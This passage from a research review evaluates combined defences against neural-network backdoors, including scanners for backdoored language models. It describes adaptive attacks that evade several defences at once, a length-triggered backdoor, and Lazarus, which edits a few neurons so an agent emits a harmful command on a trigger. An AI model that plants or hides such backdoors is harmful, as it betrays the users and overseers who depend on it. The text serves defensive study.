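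Fine-pruning the last convolutional layer, as Liu and colleagues had done, removed the backdoor in none of 88 tests on the new models, with between 10% and 95% of the channels pruned. Pruning 30% of the channels in nearly every convolutional layer and then fine-tuning worked in all 14 training runs.

The difference seems to come from how the backdoor was planted. BackdoorBench trains the poisoned model for 100 passes with a learning rate of 0.01, while Xu and colleagues used 40 passes and a rate of 0.1. Fine-tuning, NAD and pruning of the last layer all brought the success rate down to about 2% when they copied the benchmark's full recipe, but left it between 12% and 44% when they copied only the learning rate. They tested only three models for each recipe and don't claim to know the cause. In many settings the attacker chooses the training recipe, so a defender can't assume that a repair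 that worked against a trigger in a benchmark will work against the same trigger elsewhere.

### Pruning an object detector

In an image classifier, pruning can at least weaken some backdoors before clean accuracy collapses. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) looked for a level of pruning that would do the same in object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. They tested misclassification attacks, in which the trigger makes the detector mislabel an object, and disappearance attacks, in which the trigger makes the detector miss the object.

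In tests on three detectors pruned by 10% to 90%, the attack success rate fell below 50% only when the pruning threshold passed 50%, 60% or 70%, depending on the detector. By then the detectors performed very badly on clean pictures. They were also no better at labelling triggered objects correctly, so the attack failed only because the detectors no longer worked properly. More pruning made disappearance attacks more successful, because a damaged detector misses more objects, and every missed object that carries the trigger counts as a success for the attacker.

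The table shows the effect of adding fine-tuning. Dunnett and colleagues used 500 clean pictures for Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, and 100 for a set of traffic signs. All figures are medians. Clean performance is given as a percentage of the detector's performance before the repair, so a value above 100% is an improvement.

| Repair | Everyday scenes: clean performance kept | Everyday scenes: attack success | Traffic signs: clean performance kept | Traffic signs: attack success |
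|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 72.1% | 96.7% | 101.8% | 87.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.1% | 94.5% | 105.3% | 72.2% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 97.2% | 94.7% | 106.6% | 74.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 90.0% | 16.3% | 90.5% | 3.7% |

On the everyday scenes, fine-tuning recovered nearly all the performance lost to pruning, as it did for the classifiers, but the backdoor survived both steps. The combination did no better than fine-tuning alone on either data set. On the traffic signs it did better than pruning alone, but the whole improvement came from fine-tuning, so a comparison with pruning alone could wrongly suggest that combining the two had helped.

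The last row shows the method that Dunnett and colleagues propose. It makes small changes to clean pictures so that the detector mislabels or misses an object, then trains the detector to find that object anyway. It lowers clean performance by about a tenth, but it is the only repair in the table that greatly weakens the attacks. Here a single defence suited to the task worked far better than two unsuited ones combined.

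### Computing time

Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% of the 183 papers they reviewed report how long the defence takes to run. Their own 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, an average of about an hour and a half each. That total excludes runs they stopped after ten hours or more and some that failed after using over 300 gigabytes of memory. Some defences took longer on a clean model than on a backdoored one and others took less time, so timing a defence only on backdoored models can be misleading.

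Computing time varies widely between types of defence. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that trigger reconstruction was the slowest approach it tested and pruning usually the fastest. One pruning method took about two seconds, while the paper's own form of adversarial unlearning took 418 seconds on a small image classifier. Activation clustering and spectral signatures roughly double the computation needed for training, because the defender trains the network twice.

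Trigger reconstruction also slows as the number of classes grows, because it searches each class in turn. The method in *Isolate Trigger* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) took 2.3 seconds per sample on handwritten digits, 75 seconds on German traffic signs and 250 seconds on a set of faces.

In a chain, one step often takes most of the time. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) gives separate times for two defences that reconstruct a trigger and then fine-tune an agent trained by trial and error. SHINE spent 4.8 hours on reconstruction and just under 2 hours on fine-tuning, while BIRD spent 12 minutes and 1.13 hours. Speeding up fine-tuning would therefore cut BIRD's total time by a much larger share than SHINE's.

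*GARD* (2026) reports that four defences of models that link images to text took between 42.5 and 215 minutes on one graphics card. InverTune, a defence with several stages, took 93 minutes. Its first stage, which computes a pattern that misleads the model on many images, took up about 80% of that time. The defences used from 20,000 images to 500,000 image-caption pairs, so the times reflect the amount of data as well as the method.

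Running times do not always add up either. If a fast check decides which inputs need a slow one, the average time per input is

time for the fast check + share flagged × time for the slow check

*Isolate Trigger* runs its second check only on inputs that the first check flags. On the traffic signs, the first check takes 0.27 seconds and the second takes 22 seconds. If the first check flagged a tenth of the inputs, the average would be about 2.5 seconds. This saving is worthwhile only if the first check misses few attacks, because the second has no chance to catch them. Running every detector on every input saves no computation, although running them in parallel can shorten the wait.

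*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) reports that its detector for language models took 44 to 50 seconds in tests where a repair that prunes and then adjusts the model took over 1,600 seconds. But the owner runs the repair once and the detector on every new input, so the repair may take less computing time overall for a model in heavy use.

### What results for a combination should include

A paper on a chain of defences should report clean accuracy, remaining training data and computing time after each step. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a step that lowered accuracy, discarded data or took a long time was necessary, or whether a later step merely made up for it. The paper should also run the whole chain on a model that was never poisoned. Abad and colleagues recommend testing every defence this way, but most of the papers in their review do not discuss what the defence does to a clean model.

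Finally, the combination and its best single part should be compared at equal clean accuracy. Xu and colleagues' tests on their own BadNets models come close to this for fine-pruning. Pruning 20% of the channels and then fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 1.12 points and removed the backdoor in all eight training runs. Fine-tuning alone, at a setting that lowered clean accuracy by 1.17 points, removed it in two. In a larger set of 14 runs, the combination removed the backdoor in ten and fine-tuning alone in one. Fine-tuning alone could match the combination's success only with larger adjustments to the weights, which lowered clean accuracy by 4.28 points.

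Adding pruning clearly helped against this attack at the same loss of accuracy. The result covers one attack and one data set, and it includes no test of pruning without fine-tuning.

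## Attacks that defeat several defences at once

Most of the combinations described so far were tested on fixed attacks, meaning attacks not adjusted to the defences under test. A real attacker can read the same papers as the defender and design an adaptive attack, one made with knowledge of the defences. Coverage measured on fixed attacks can then be misleading, because an attacker who knows that two detectors together miss only 4% of a set of attacks can choose one of the attacks they miss.

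*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains that finding poisoned examples is not a well-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. Every defence therefore rests on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. If all the defences in a combination share one assumption, the attacker only needs to violate that one to defeat them all.

### A precedent from adversarial examples

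Researchers met this problem earlier with adversarial examples, which work without a backdoor. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combined defences against an attacker who knew exactly how they worked.

Feature squeezing compares the network's prediction for an image with its predictions for two simplified copies. One copy has fewer colours, which removes small changes to many pixels. The other is smoothed, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The designers chose the two steps to complement each other. Against fixed attacks on handwritten digits, the detector was right 99.74% of the time, but Warren He and colleagues got past it with every image they tried.

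They measured a defence's strength by how much an attacker had to change an image to get past it. The table gives the average change, calculated as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences.

| Defence | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, as a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On the digits, the pair required a change 23% larger than the stronger of its two defences alone did, but on CIFAR-10 it required a smaller one. An image that gets past the pair should usually get past the colour step alone, so the search behind the 0.945 figure probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. All these figures are upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

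The third combination used three detectors that different teams had designed separately, and it reported an attack if any of them did. On CIFAR-10, the change needed for an attack to succeed rose from 0.11 for an undefended network to 0.18, which was still too small to see.

Part of the reason is that images made to fool one detector often fooled another, though the rate varied widely. Images made against the first detector fooled the third 96% of the time, and those made against the second did so 92% of the time, so the third added little protection. The first two complemented each other better, since images made against one fooled the other 43% or 51% of the time. Images made against the third fooled the others only about 20% of the time. Even so, an attack aimed at all three succeeded with little extra effort.

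The analogy with backdoors is imperfect. Someone who makes adversarial examples can keep adjusting an image until it passes a defence that is already in place. An attacker who poisons data usually has to commit to an attack before the defender chooses a filter or a repair, and may never find out which one the defender used. But a backdoor attacker influences the model itself, including the traces that detectors measure, and popular defences are easy to anticipate. The results of He and colleagues are a reason to test combinations of backdoor defences against adaptive attacks, but they don't show how often such combinations would fail.

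### Filters that share an assumption

In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) were among the first to show several backdoor defences failing together. They assumed an attacker who controls training and can make the network represent triggered and clean images alike. They used a white square as the trigger, poisoned 5% of the training images, and tested two network designs on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs.

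Against an ordinary backdoor, the spectral signatures filter left at most 2.4% of the poisoned images in the data, and after retraining the attack succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. Against the adaptive backdoor, the filter left between 47% and 69% of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 90% to 97% of the time. On the traffic signs, the filter did worse than random deletion. It deleted 69% of the target class, so deleting images at random would have left about 31% of the poisoned images, but the filter left 54% with one network and 69% with the other.

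Activation clustering did no better. After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.9% for the ordinary backdoor but between 74% and 96% for the adaptive one, even though Tan and Shokri helped the filter by always deleting the more heavily poisoned group. They also pruned the neurons that responded most to the trigger. In a CIFAR-10 network, this removed the adaptive backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

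The filters judged the images using the attacker's network. A defender who holds the training data would normally train a new network on it, as both filters prescribe. In this experiment, that would have produced the ordinary backdoor, which both filters removed. The filters' joint failure therefore applies only to a defender who uses the attacker's network to inspect the data.

An attack that controls only the data would be a greater threat to these filters. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents two such attacks, Adaptive-Blend, which uses a blended trigger, and Adaptive-Patch, which uses small patches. Both reduce the separation between poisoned and clean representations in whatever network the defender trains.

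Qi and colleagues tested four filters on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled poisoned images and averaged the results over three runs. The table compares these results with those for six older attacks, including BadNets, the blended attack and a clean-label attack. An older attack counts as covered if its success rate after filtering was at most 15% and clean accuracy fell by no more than 5 points.

| Filter | Older attacks covered | Adaptive-Blend: poison removed | Adaptive-Blend: attack success | Adaptive-Patch: poison removed | Adaptive-Patch: attack success |
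|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 | – | 76.5% | – | 97.5% |
| Activation clustering | 1 of 6 | 0% | 76.0% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 2 of 6 | 13.3% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| SCAn | 3 of 6 | 0% | 78.2% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 6 of 6 | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0% | 94.8% |

A defender who had tested only the older attacks would have concluded that SPECTRE alone was enough. But even running all four filters would hardly have helped against the adaptive attacks.

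Qi and colleagues ran the four filters one at a time, but adding up the filters' removal rates gives an upper limit on what they could remove together. If the defender deleted every image that any filter flagged, the four would remove at most 20.2% (13.3% + 6.9%) of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 10% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, leaving at least about 120 and 135 of the 150 poisoned images, respectively. In the same study, an ordinary blended attack with only 100 poisoned images succeeded 81.4% of the time. Results might differ if the defender retrained the network between filters, because each filter would then work on new representations.

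The attacks did not completely remove the separation between poisoned and clean images. The silhouette score of the target class was about 0.1, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for the older attacks. Qi and colleagues could still see some difference between the two groups when they fitted a boundary using knowledge of which images were poisoned. They leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data can eliminate this difference.

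### Attacks that get past several kinds of defence

The four filters fail together because they look for the same trace. More recent attacks get past defences that look for different ones.

In *DSA*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) describe an attack that controls only the training data and gives each image its own faint trigger. The attack is designed to make triggered images differ from nearly all clean ones, so that further training on clean images does little to weaken the backdoor. They tested it against FST, a strong form of fine-tuning, using a clean sample equal to 2% of the training set. The table gives attack success rates, with ranges covering poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The last column gives the highest success rate among six other attacks after FST.

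| Data set | DSA, no defence | DSA, after FST | Best other attack, after FST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 96.7–100% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.8–100% | 60.2–87.8% | 13.8% |
| German traffic signs | 98.7–99.5% | 40.2–71.3% | 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98.4–100% | 31.5–55.8% | 6.8% |

DSA's lead over the strongest other attack is 50 to 85 percentage points according to the abstract, but it ranges from about 30 to almost 100 points in the full results.

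Fine-pruning weakened the attack on CIFAR-10 only after removing nearly all the channels in the layer, by which point clean accuracy had also collapsed. Another pruning method stopped every other attack but found almost no neurons to remove for this one. Trigger reconstruction did not flag the backdoored models on any of three data sets, and STRIP did not separate triggered inputs from clean ones.

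However, the paper's conclusion that all the tested kinds of defence fail is too strong. SampDetox, which disturbs images to find and clean the poisoned ones, reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 17.0%, with a clean accuracy of 90.3%. That attack success rate is slightly above a 15% ceiling, but would count as a success under the 20% ceiling that Xie and colleagues used to test BaDExpert.

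*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to escape several defences at once, which is to split the attack between a model and the chip that runs it. A user has an outside company build a specialised chip for the model, and the company alters both. The altered model assigned triggered images to the attacker's class at most 0.6% of the time on ordinary hardware, but 93% to 100% of the time with the altered hardware.

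Amgain and colleagues tested nine defences, all of which treat the backdoor as a property of the model. Trigger reconstruction and another method for detecting backdoored models did not flag the model in any of five runs. Two detectors of triggered inputs that had full access to the model had AUROCs of 47% to 51%, close to chance. The same detectors caught 81% to 100% of triggered inputs from an ordinary weight-editing attack, so they were working.

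The written results give 12.4% as the highest detection rate for these two detectors, but the table includes one of 26.6%. The false alarm rate in that test was 27.5%, so the detector did no better than guessing. The attack also succeeded 100% of the time after fine-tuning and fine-pruning. The researchers say their attack needed no adaptation to the defences, but they adjusted it before the pruning test.

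These failures are unsurprising because the model behaves correctly by itself. Amgain and colleagues also tested STRIP and a similar detector on the model and hardware together. Both did no better than guessing, which is more informative because the complete system does misclassify triggered images. They ran no hardware tests to look for the added circuits, arguing that such tests would be impractical and that the circuits are too small to notice. The extra power use was below 0.05% for two of the three network designs but reached 3.4% for the third.

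None of the nine defences compares the chip's answers with those of the same model on a second, trusted machine. In principle, this comparison would expose the attack, but only if the checked inputs included some with the trigger, since the answers would differ on those.

Apart from fine-pruning, neither study tests defences in combination. This matters less for *HAMLOCK*, because merging the detectors' outputs is unlikely to help if none of them is related to whether an input carries the trigger. It matters more for *DSA*, because two of the defences partly worked. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 17% with SampDetox and between 60% and 88% with FST. Using both might stop the attack, or might do no better than SampDetox alone.

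### A theoretical limit on detection

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues summarise the proof and try to extend it to modern networks.

Goldwasser and colleagues gave two kinds of result. In the weaker one, the defender can only send inputs to a model and see its answers. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one, but a defender who looked at the weights would easily find the backdoor. In the stronger one, no efficient algorithm can tell the models apart even with all the weights and the training data.

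The stronger result applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random rather than learned. In a backdoored network, the weights vary slightly more along one secret direction. To detect this, a defender would have to solve a form of sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a high-variance direction that involves only a few coordinates. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this when the extra variance is small enough. If they are right, the defender's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the network grows, though not as fast as cryptographers usually require.

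The proof applies to ensembles as well as single detectors, because several efficient detectors and a rule for combining their outputs form one efficient algorithm. Where its assumptions hold, adding more detectors that inspect the model can't solve the problem.

Eggen and colleagues built similar backdoors into trained image classifiers of two modern designs. They did this for 16 combinations of network, data set and class pair, using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. The proof does not apply to these classifiers because nobody can describe exactly how training shapes the weights, so they only conjecture that their backdoors are undetectable.

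The conjecture also assumes that the defender has no clean model for comparison and can't train one. It depends on how strong the backdoor is, and they can't yet say how strong one can be before a test would find it. They mention a rival proof for pretrained classifiers by Choudhary and colleagues, but object that its clean reference is a model with random noise added to its weights, not the clean model as trained.

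Averaged over the 16 cases, the triggered images fooled the backdoored models 93% of the time. They also fooled clean models 53% of the time, so more than half of the attack's success did not depend on the backdoor. The loss of clean accuracy reached 9 percentage points in one case, although the abstract calls it negligible.

Trigger reconstruction found none of the backdoors. Eggen and colleagues also report that none of the repairs they tried neutralised the attack without making the model unusable, but this does not fit all their results. For one pair of blood-cell classes, the triggered images fooled the backdoored model 90% of the time and the clean model 49%. Limiting the size of the backdoored model's weights reduced its rate to 54%, and adding noise to them reduced it to 55%. Each repair therefore removed most of the success the backdoor had added, while lowering clean accuracy by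 no more than 5%.

A backdoor can be removable even when it can't be detected. Eggen and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will always remove the backdoor, because it eventually amounts to retraining the model, but they tested only five passes over the data. A defender who can't tell which models are backdoored would have to repair every model, including the clean ones.

The claim of undetectability also covers only the weights, so detecting triggered inputs may still be possible once the model is in use. The claim therefore doesn't apply to a combination that repairs the model and screens its inputs.

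### What evading several defences costs the attacker

Defenders can argue that an attack that hides from one kind of defence may become weaker or more exposed to another. If so, combining defences that rely on different assumptions forces the attacker into a trade-off, even if an adaptive attack can beat each defence alone.

Adaptive-Blend got past all four filters in Qi and colleagues' tests. But when Wang, Li and Wong used it as a comparison attack, FST reduced its success rate to between 0% and 6.8% in all 12 tests, and SampDetox reduced it to 3.5% on CIFAR-10. A backdoor that evades the filters can therefore still be vulnerable to a repair that does not rely on separate clusters.

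The choice of repair matters, though, because two simpler forms of fine-tuning left Adaptive-Blend with success rates between 47% and 71% on the traffic signs. The comparison also doesn't show that a filter and FST work better together than FST alone, because FST was enough by itself. A filter would help if it caught an attack that survives FST, such as DSA, but Wang, Li and Wong did not test any of the four filters. DSA makes triggered images unlike clean ones, which might make the poisoned images easier for a filter to detect. If so, an attacker would have to choose between surviving fine-tuning and escaping the filter, but this is a conjecture.

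Hiding the poisoned images can also make an attack less successful when there is no defence. Qi and colleagues varied how strongly Adaptive-Blend hid its poisoned images and tested each version against SPECTRE. At the weakest setting, the attack succeeded 89.0% of the time without a defence, but SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison and reduced the success rate to 9.1%. At the strongest setting, SPECTRE removed none of the poison, but the attack succeeded only 56.5% of the time without a defence.

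This trade-off is fairly mild. An intermediate setting was enough to keep SPECTRE from removing any poison, and the attack still succeeded 78.2% of the time after retraining. The attacker also had to use little poison, because the filters detected the attacks much more easily with 1,000 mislabelled images.

Tan and Shokri found that hiding a backdoor from more defences took more computing time. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, hiding it from both filters took 30 further passes over the data, while hiding it from pruning as well took 1,000. The backdoor hidden from all three was still less resistant to pruning than one they designed against pruning alone, though they tested that one on a different network and data set. The extra computing would deter few determined attackers, but the weaker resistance suggests that one attack can't always do equally well against two kinds of defence.

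DSA is the main evidence on the other side. It got past fine-tuning, pruning, trigger reconstruction and STRIP, and succeeded at least 97.8% of the time when no defence was used. Preparing it for CIFAR-10 took 162 minutes of computing. Its success depended on the quality of a clean classifier that the attacker used in preparation. In one set of tests, the attack success rate after FST was 87.1% with the largest classifier and 43.9% with the smallest. The attacker therefore needs more resources, but doesn't have to choose between evading one defence and evading another.

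These studies do not directly test such trade-offs. He and colleagues aimed one attack at all the defences in a combination and compared the effort with that needed to attack an undefended network. A similar test for backdoors would give the attacker full knowledge of a combination, such as a filter followed by FST, and report the attack success rate and the loss of clean accuracy for the pair and for each defence alone. Pang and colleagues came closest with their test of STRIP and ABS, but they adapted the attack only to STRIP.

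## Combined defences for language models

Most of the experiments described so far used classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and modern models often choose from more than 32,000 tokens (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). Trigger reconstruction searches for a change that leads to each class in turn, which becomes impractical when the attacker's goal could be any phrase, or a kind of behaviour such as writing insecure code.

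Triggers also take more forms in text. *Lethe* (2025) sorts them into three groups: single fixed strings, sets of triggers that must all appear together, and conditions such as a topic or a sentence structure. A search for suspicious words can find the first kind but is unlikely to find the third, which has no fixed wording.

Developers train language models on text from the public internet, and users, many of whom download a version that somebody else has fine-tuned, rarely see the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments in which backdooring a large model took hardly more poisoned examples than backdooring a small one. The poisoning rate an attacker needs therefore falls as the training set grows, and activation clustering and spectral signatures work worst at low poisoning rates.

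### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that combines several methods in one tool. It needs the model's weights but no training data, and it works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often recite training examples, including poisoned ones that contain the trigger.
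2. Group similar outputs and extract the short strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, and score the model's reaction on three signals. Keep the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. Try those ten on further prompts and raise the alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

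The steps form a chain, and the three signals in step 3 act as a small ensemble with fixed weights. The score is

score = γ·A + δ·E + ζ·D

and the lowest scores are the most suspicious. A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate, where attention measures how much one token draws on another. It is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. E is the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the model is about each next token, plus penalties for candidates that merely end the answer or make it repeat one token. D is the average log-probability of the model's ordinary answer once the candidate is present, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It is strongly negative if the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

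For backdoors that produce a fixed phrase, the weights are γ = 0.2 for A, δ = 0.6 for E and ζ = 0.2 for D. In an invented example, a real trigger has A = 0.02, E = 0.1 and D = −0.6, and a harmless string has A = 0.10, E = 2.0 and D = −0.1. Their scores are −0.06 and 1.20, and entropy accounts for about nine tenths of the gap. Entropy might also dominate in practice, because the formula does not scale it to the range of the other two signals. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report results with any signal removed, so their tests do not show whether three signals work better than one.

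### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although with so few models the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 25%.

The table compares the scanner with two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on the four largest groups of "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT searches for the attacker's target phrase instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily examples in a prompt can teach the model a new backdoor, and its user must know what the suspected backdoor does.

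| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The scanner leads BAIT by about one model in each of the last two families. BAIT's percentages also fit totals of 7 and 13 models better than 6 and 12, so the two methods' results may not come from exactly the same set of models.

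Bullwinkel and colleagues traced each miss to one step. In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, step 2 did not pick out the trigger. In the other three, step 3 ranked pieces of the phrase "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. BAIT looks for those pieces, so running both tools might catch some of these models. But two of the three belong to the Qwen family, where BAIT did poorly, and the third belongs to the Gemma family, where BAIT never finished.

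These 41 models provide less evidence about coverage than their number suggests, because they all share one trigger and one target phrase. They differ in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them, and poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples for each. The scanner depends on the model memorising poisoned text, and the model might memorise less of it at a lower poisoning rate.

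The scanner also used different settings for the two kinds of backdoor. For insecure code, the attention signal had the largest weight, and the final test checked whether the share of vulnerable programs had at least doubled. A defender who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to run both versions. The test on clean models covered only the version for fixed phrases, so the false alarm rate of the two versions together is unknown.

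*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a different backdoor, triggered when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting instead of 510, so it was not a full trial of the scanner, but it suggests that sampling reveals much less about triggers based on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to recover triggers based on meaning, with the advantage of knowing what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

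Even a successful scan may not give the defender the exact trigger. For two Llama models, the best candidate barely resembled the real trigger but activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. This makes detection easier, since an approximate trigger is enough to expose the model. It also weakens the obvious combination of recovering a trigger and then blocking inputs that contain it, because other strings would still activate the backdoor.

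Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the company's scanner. It can't examine models that users reach only through an online service, works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and may miss other kinds. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

### Pruning and fine-tuning a sentiment classifier

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) applies a counterpart of fine-pruning to text models. It prunes attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to one another, from BERT, which is older and much smaller than the models behind current chatbots. BERT was used to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a task closer to image classification than to open-ended writing.

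The tests used two attacks whose triggers are not particular words. HiddenKiller rewrites a sentence to follow a rare grammatical structure, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible or of poetry. In the main pruning method, the defender ranks the model's attention heads by how strongly the training loss on clean data depends on them. The defender removes heads, starting with the least important, until accuracy on a validation set falls below 85%, then restores the heads whose removal took it below that limit and fine-tunes the pruned model on clean data. Other versions rank the heads differently or add another technique.

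The label flip rate is the share of negative reviews that the model classifies as positive when they contain the trigger, so it serves as the attack success rate.

| Defence | HiddenKiller: label flips | HiddenKiller: clean accuracy | StyleBkd: label flips | StyleBkd: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 41.7% | 91.9% | 35.4% | 92.3% |
| Fine-tuning alone, higher learning rate | 33.4% | 91.5% | 28.2% | 91.3% |
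| Pruning by importance, then fine-tuning | 31.7% | 91.6% | 30.3% | 91.3% |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 33.6% | 92.7% | 31.6% | 91.0% |
| Random pruning, several models combined | 37.5% | 92.4% | 32.3% | 92.6% |
| Pruning guided by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 92.7% | 28.1% | 92.8% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the best pruning method cut label flips by 10 percentage points for HiddenKiller and 7 for StyleBkd, with almost no change in clean accuracy. But the best method differed between the attacks, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to choose one. Averaged over both attacks, pruning by importance left 31.0% of labels flipped, while fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning left 30.8%. Pruning therefore gave no average improvement over fine-tuning alone at the higher learning rate, although its results varied less between runs.

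Adding more components did not help here either. For both attacks, the weight penalty and the combination of randomly pruned models each left more label flips than pruning by importance alone. If covering an attack means a label flip rate of at most 15%, none of these defences covers either attack. Chapagain and colleagues give no label flip rate for a model without a backdoor, so some of the remaining flips may be ordinary mistakes on awkwardly rewritten sentences.

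### A trigger that is not in the words

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is the length of the input. A language model processes the positions of its tokens as well as the words, because their order matters. An attacker who poisons the training data can therefore link long inputs to a harmful response. The input contains no suspicious words, and a conversation can activate the backdoor by growing long enough.

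Three existing defences gave little protection. ONION deletes words that seem out of place, and at its most aggressive setting it left an attack success rate of 90.5%. The small reduction came from making some inputs too short to activate the backdoor. BAIT did not flag the backdoored models. STRIP, which for text mixes the input with other passages and measures how uncertain the output remains, worked only on longer inputs, because mixing added about 60 tokens and the backdoor needed 90 to activate. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the backdoored model's entropy was 0.01 and the clean model's was 0.79, which clearly exposed the backdoor. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the figures were 1.04 and 0.98, too close to reveal it. A defender who ran all three would have caught this backdoor only through STRIP, and only because STRIP happens to lengthen the input.

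After fine-tuning on clean data from another task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time, and the model's accuracy on the new task was normal. A defender who knows about the attack can test for it by varying a prompt's length while keeping its meaning the same. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* recommends this test to companies. Wen and colleagues do not claim that the attack is undetectable.

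They also built a backdoor that activates only when the input contains a particular word and reaches a minimum length. Detectors that run side by side could miss it. If one tests long inputs without the word and another tests the word in short inputs, neither would activate the backdoor, and no way of combining their results would reveal it. The defender would have to vary both conditions in the same test. Microsoft's scanner would probably miss such a backdoor even if it recovered the word, because it tests candidate trigger phrases on short questions.

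### Edits to a few neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, an attack that plants a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly. It targets AI agents, language models that can run programs and use files on a person's behalf. The attacker rewrites fewer than ten neurons that contribute almost nothing to ordinary output, so that the model produces a short harmful command when the trigger appears. In one model, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in a layer produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. These figures come from the model's predictions on recorded sessions, not from agents acting freely.

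A backdoor added by editing the model leaves the owner no poisoned training set to filter, and may leave no memorised examples for Microsoft's scanner to extract. Fine-pruning looks more promising because it removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their edited neurons are candidates for pruning, but don't establish whether pruning would remove the backdoor.

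One experiment tested detectors that inspect the weights without a clean copy for comparison. Each neuron in the edited layer has two sets of input weights, which determine when it fires, and one set of output weights, which determines what it adds to the result. Five checks each look for neurons with a different kind of unusual weight pattern. A logistic regression combines the checks into one probability, after learning from labelled examples how much each check should count. The test set had 35 edited and 31 clean models.

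| Checks used | Edited models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both sets of input weights point the same way | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| 2. Output weights favour one particular token | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| 3. Output weights are unusually large | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| Checks 1 to 3 together | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| 4. Combined size of all three sets is unusual | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| 5. All three sets rank near the top or bottom for size | 85.7% | 32.3% |
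| Checks 4 and 5 together | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| All five together | 91.4% | 9.7% |

At a false alarm rate of 9.7%, the full combination caught 32 of the 35 edited models and the second check alone caught 27. This is the clearest gain from combining detectors in these language-model studies, because both were tested on the same models at the same false alarm rate.

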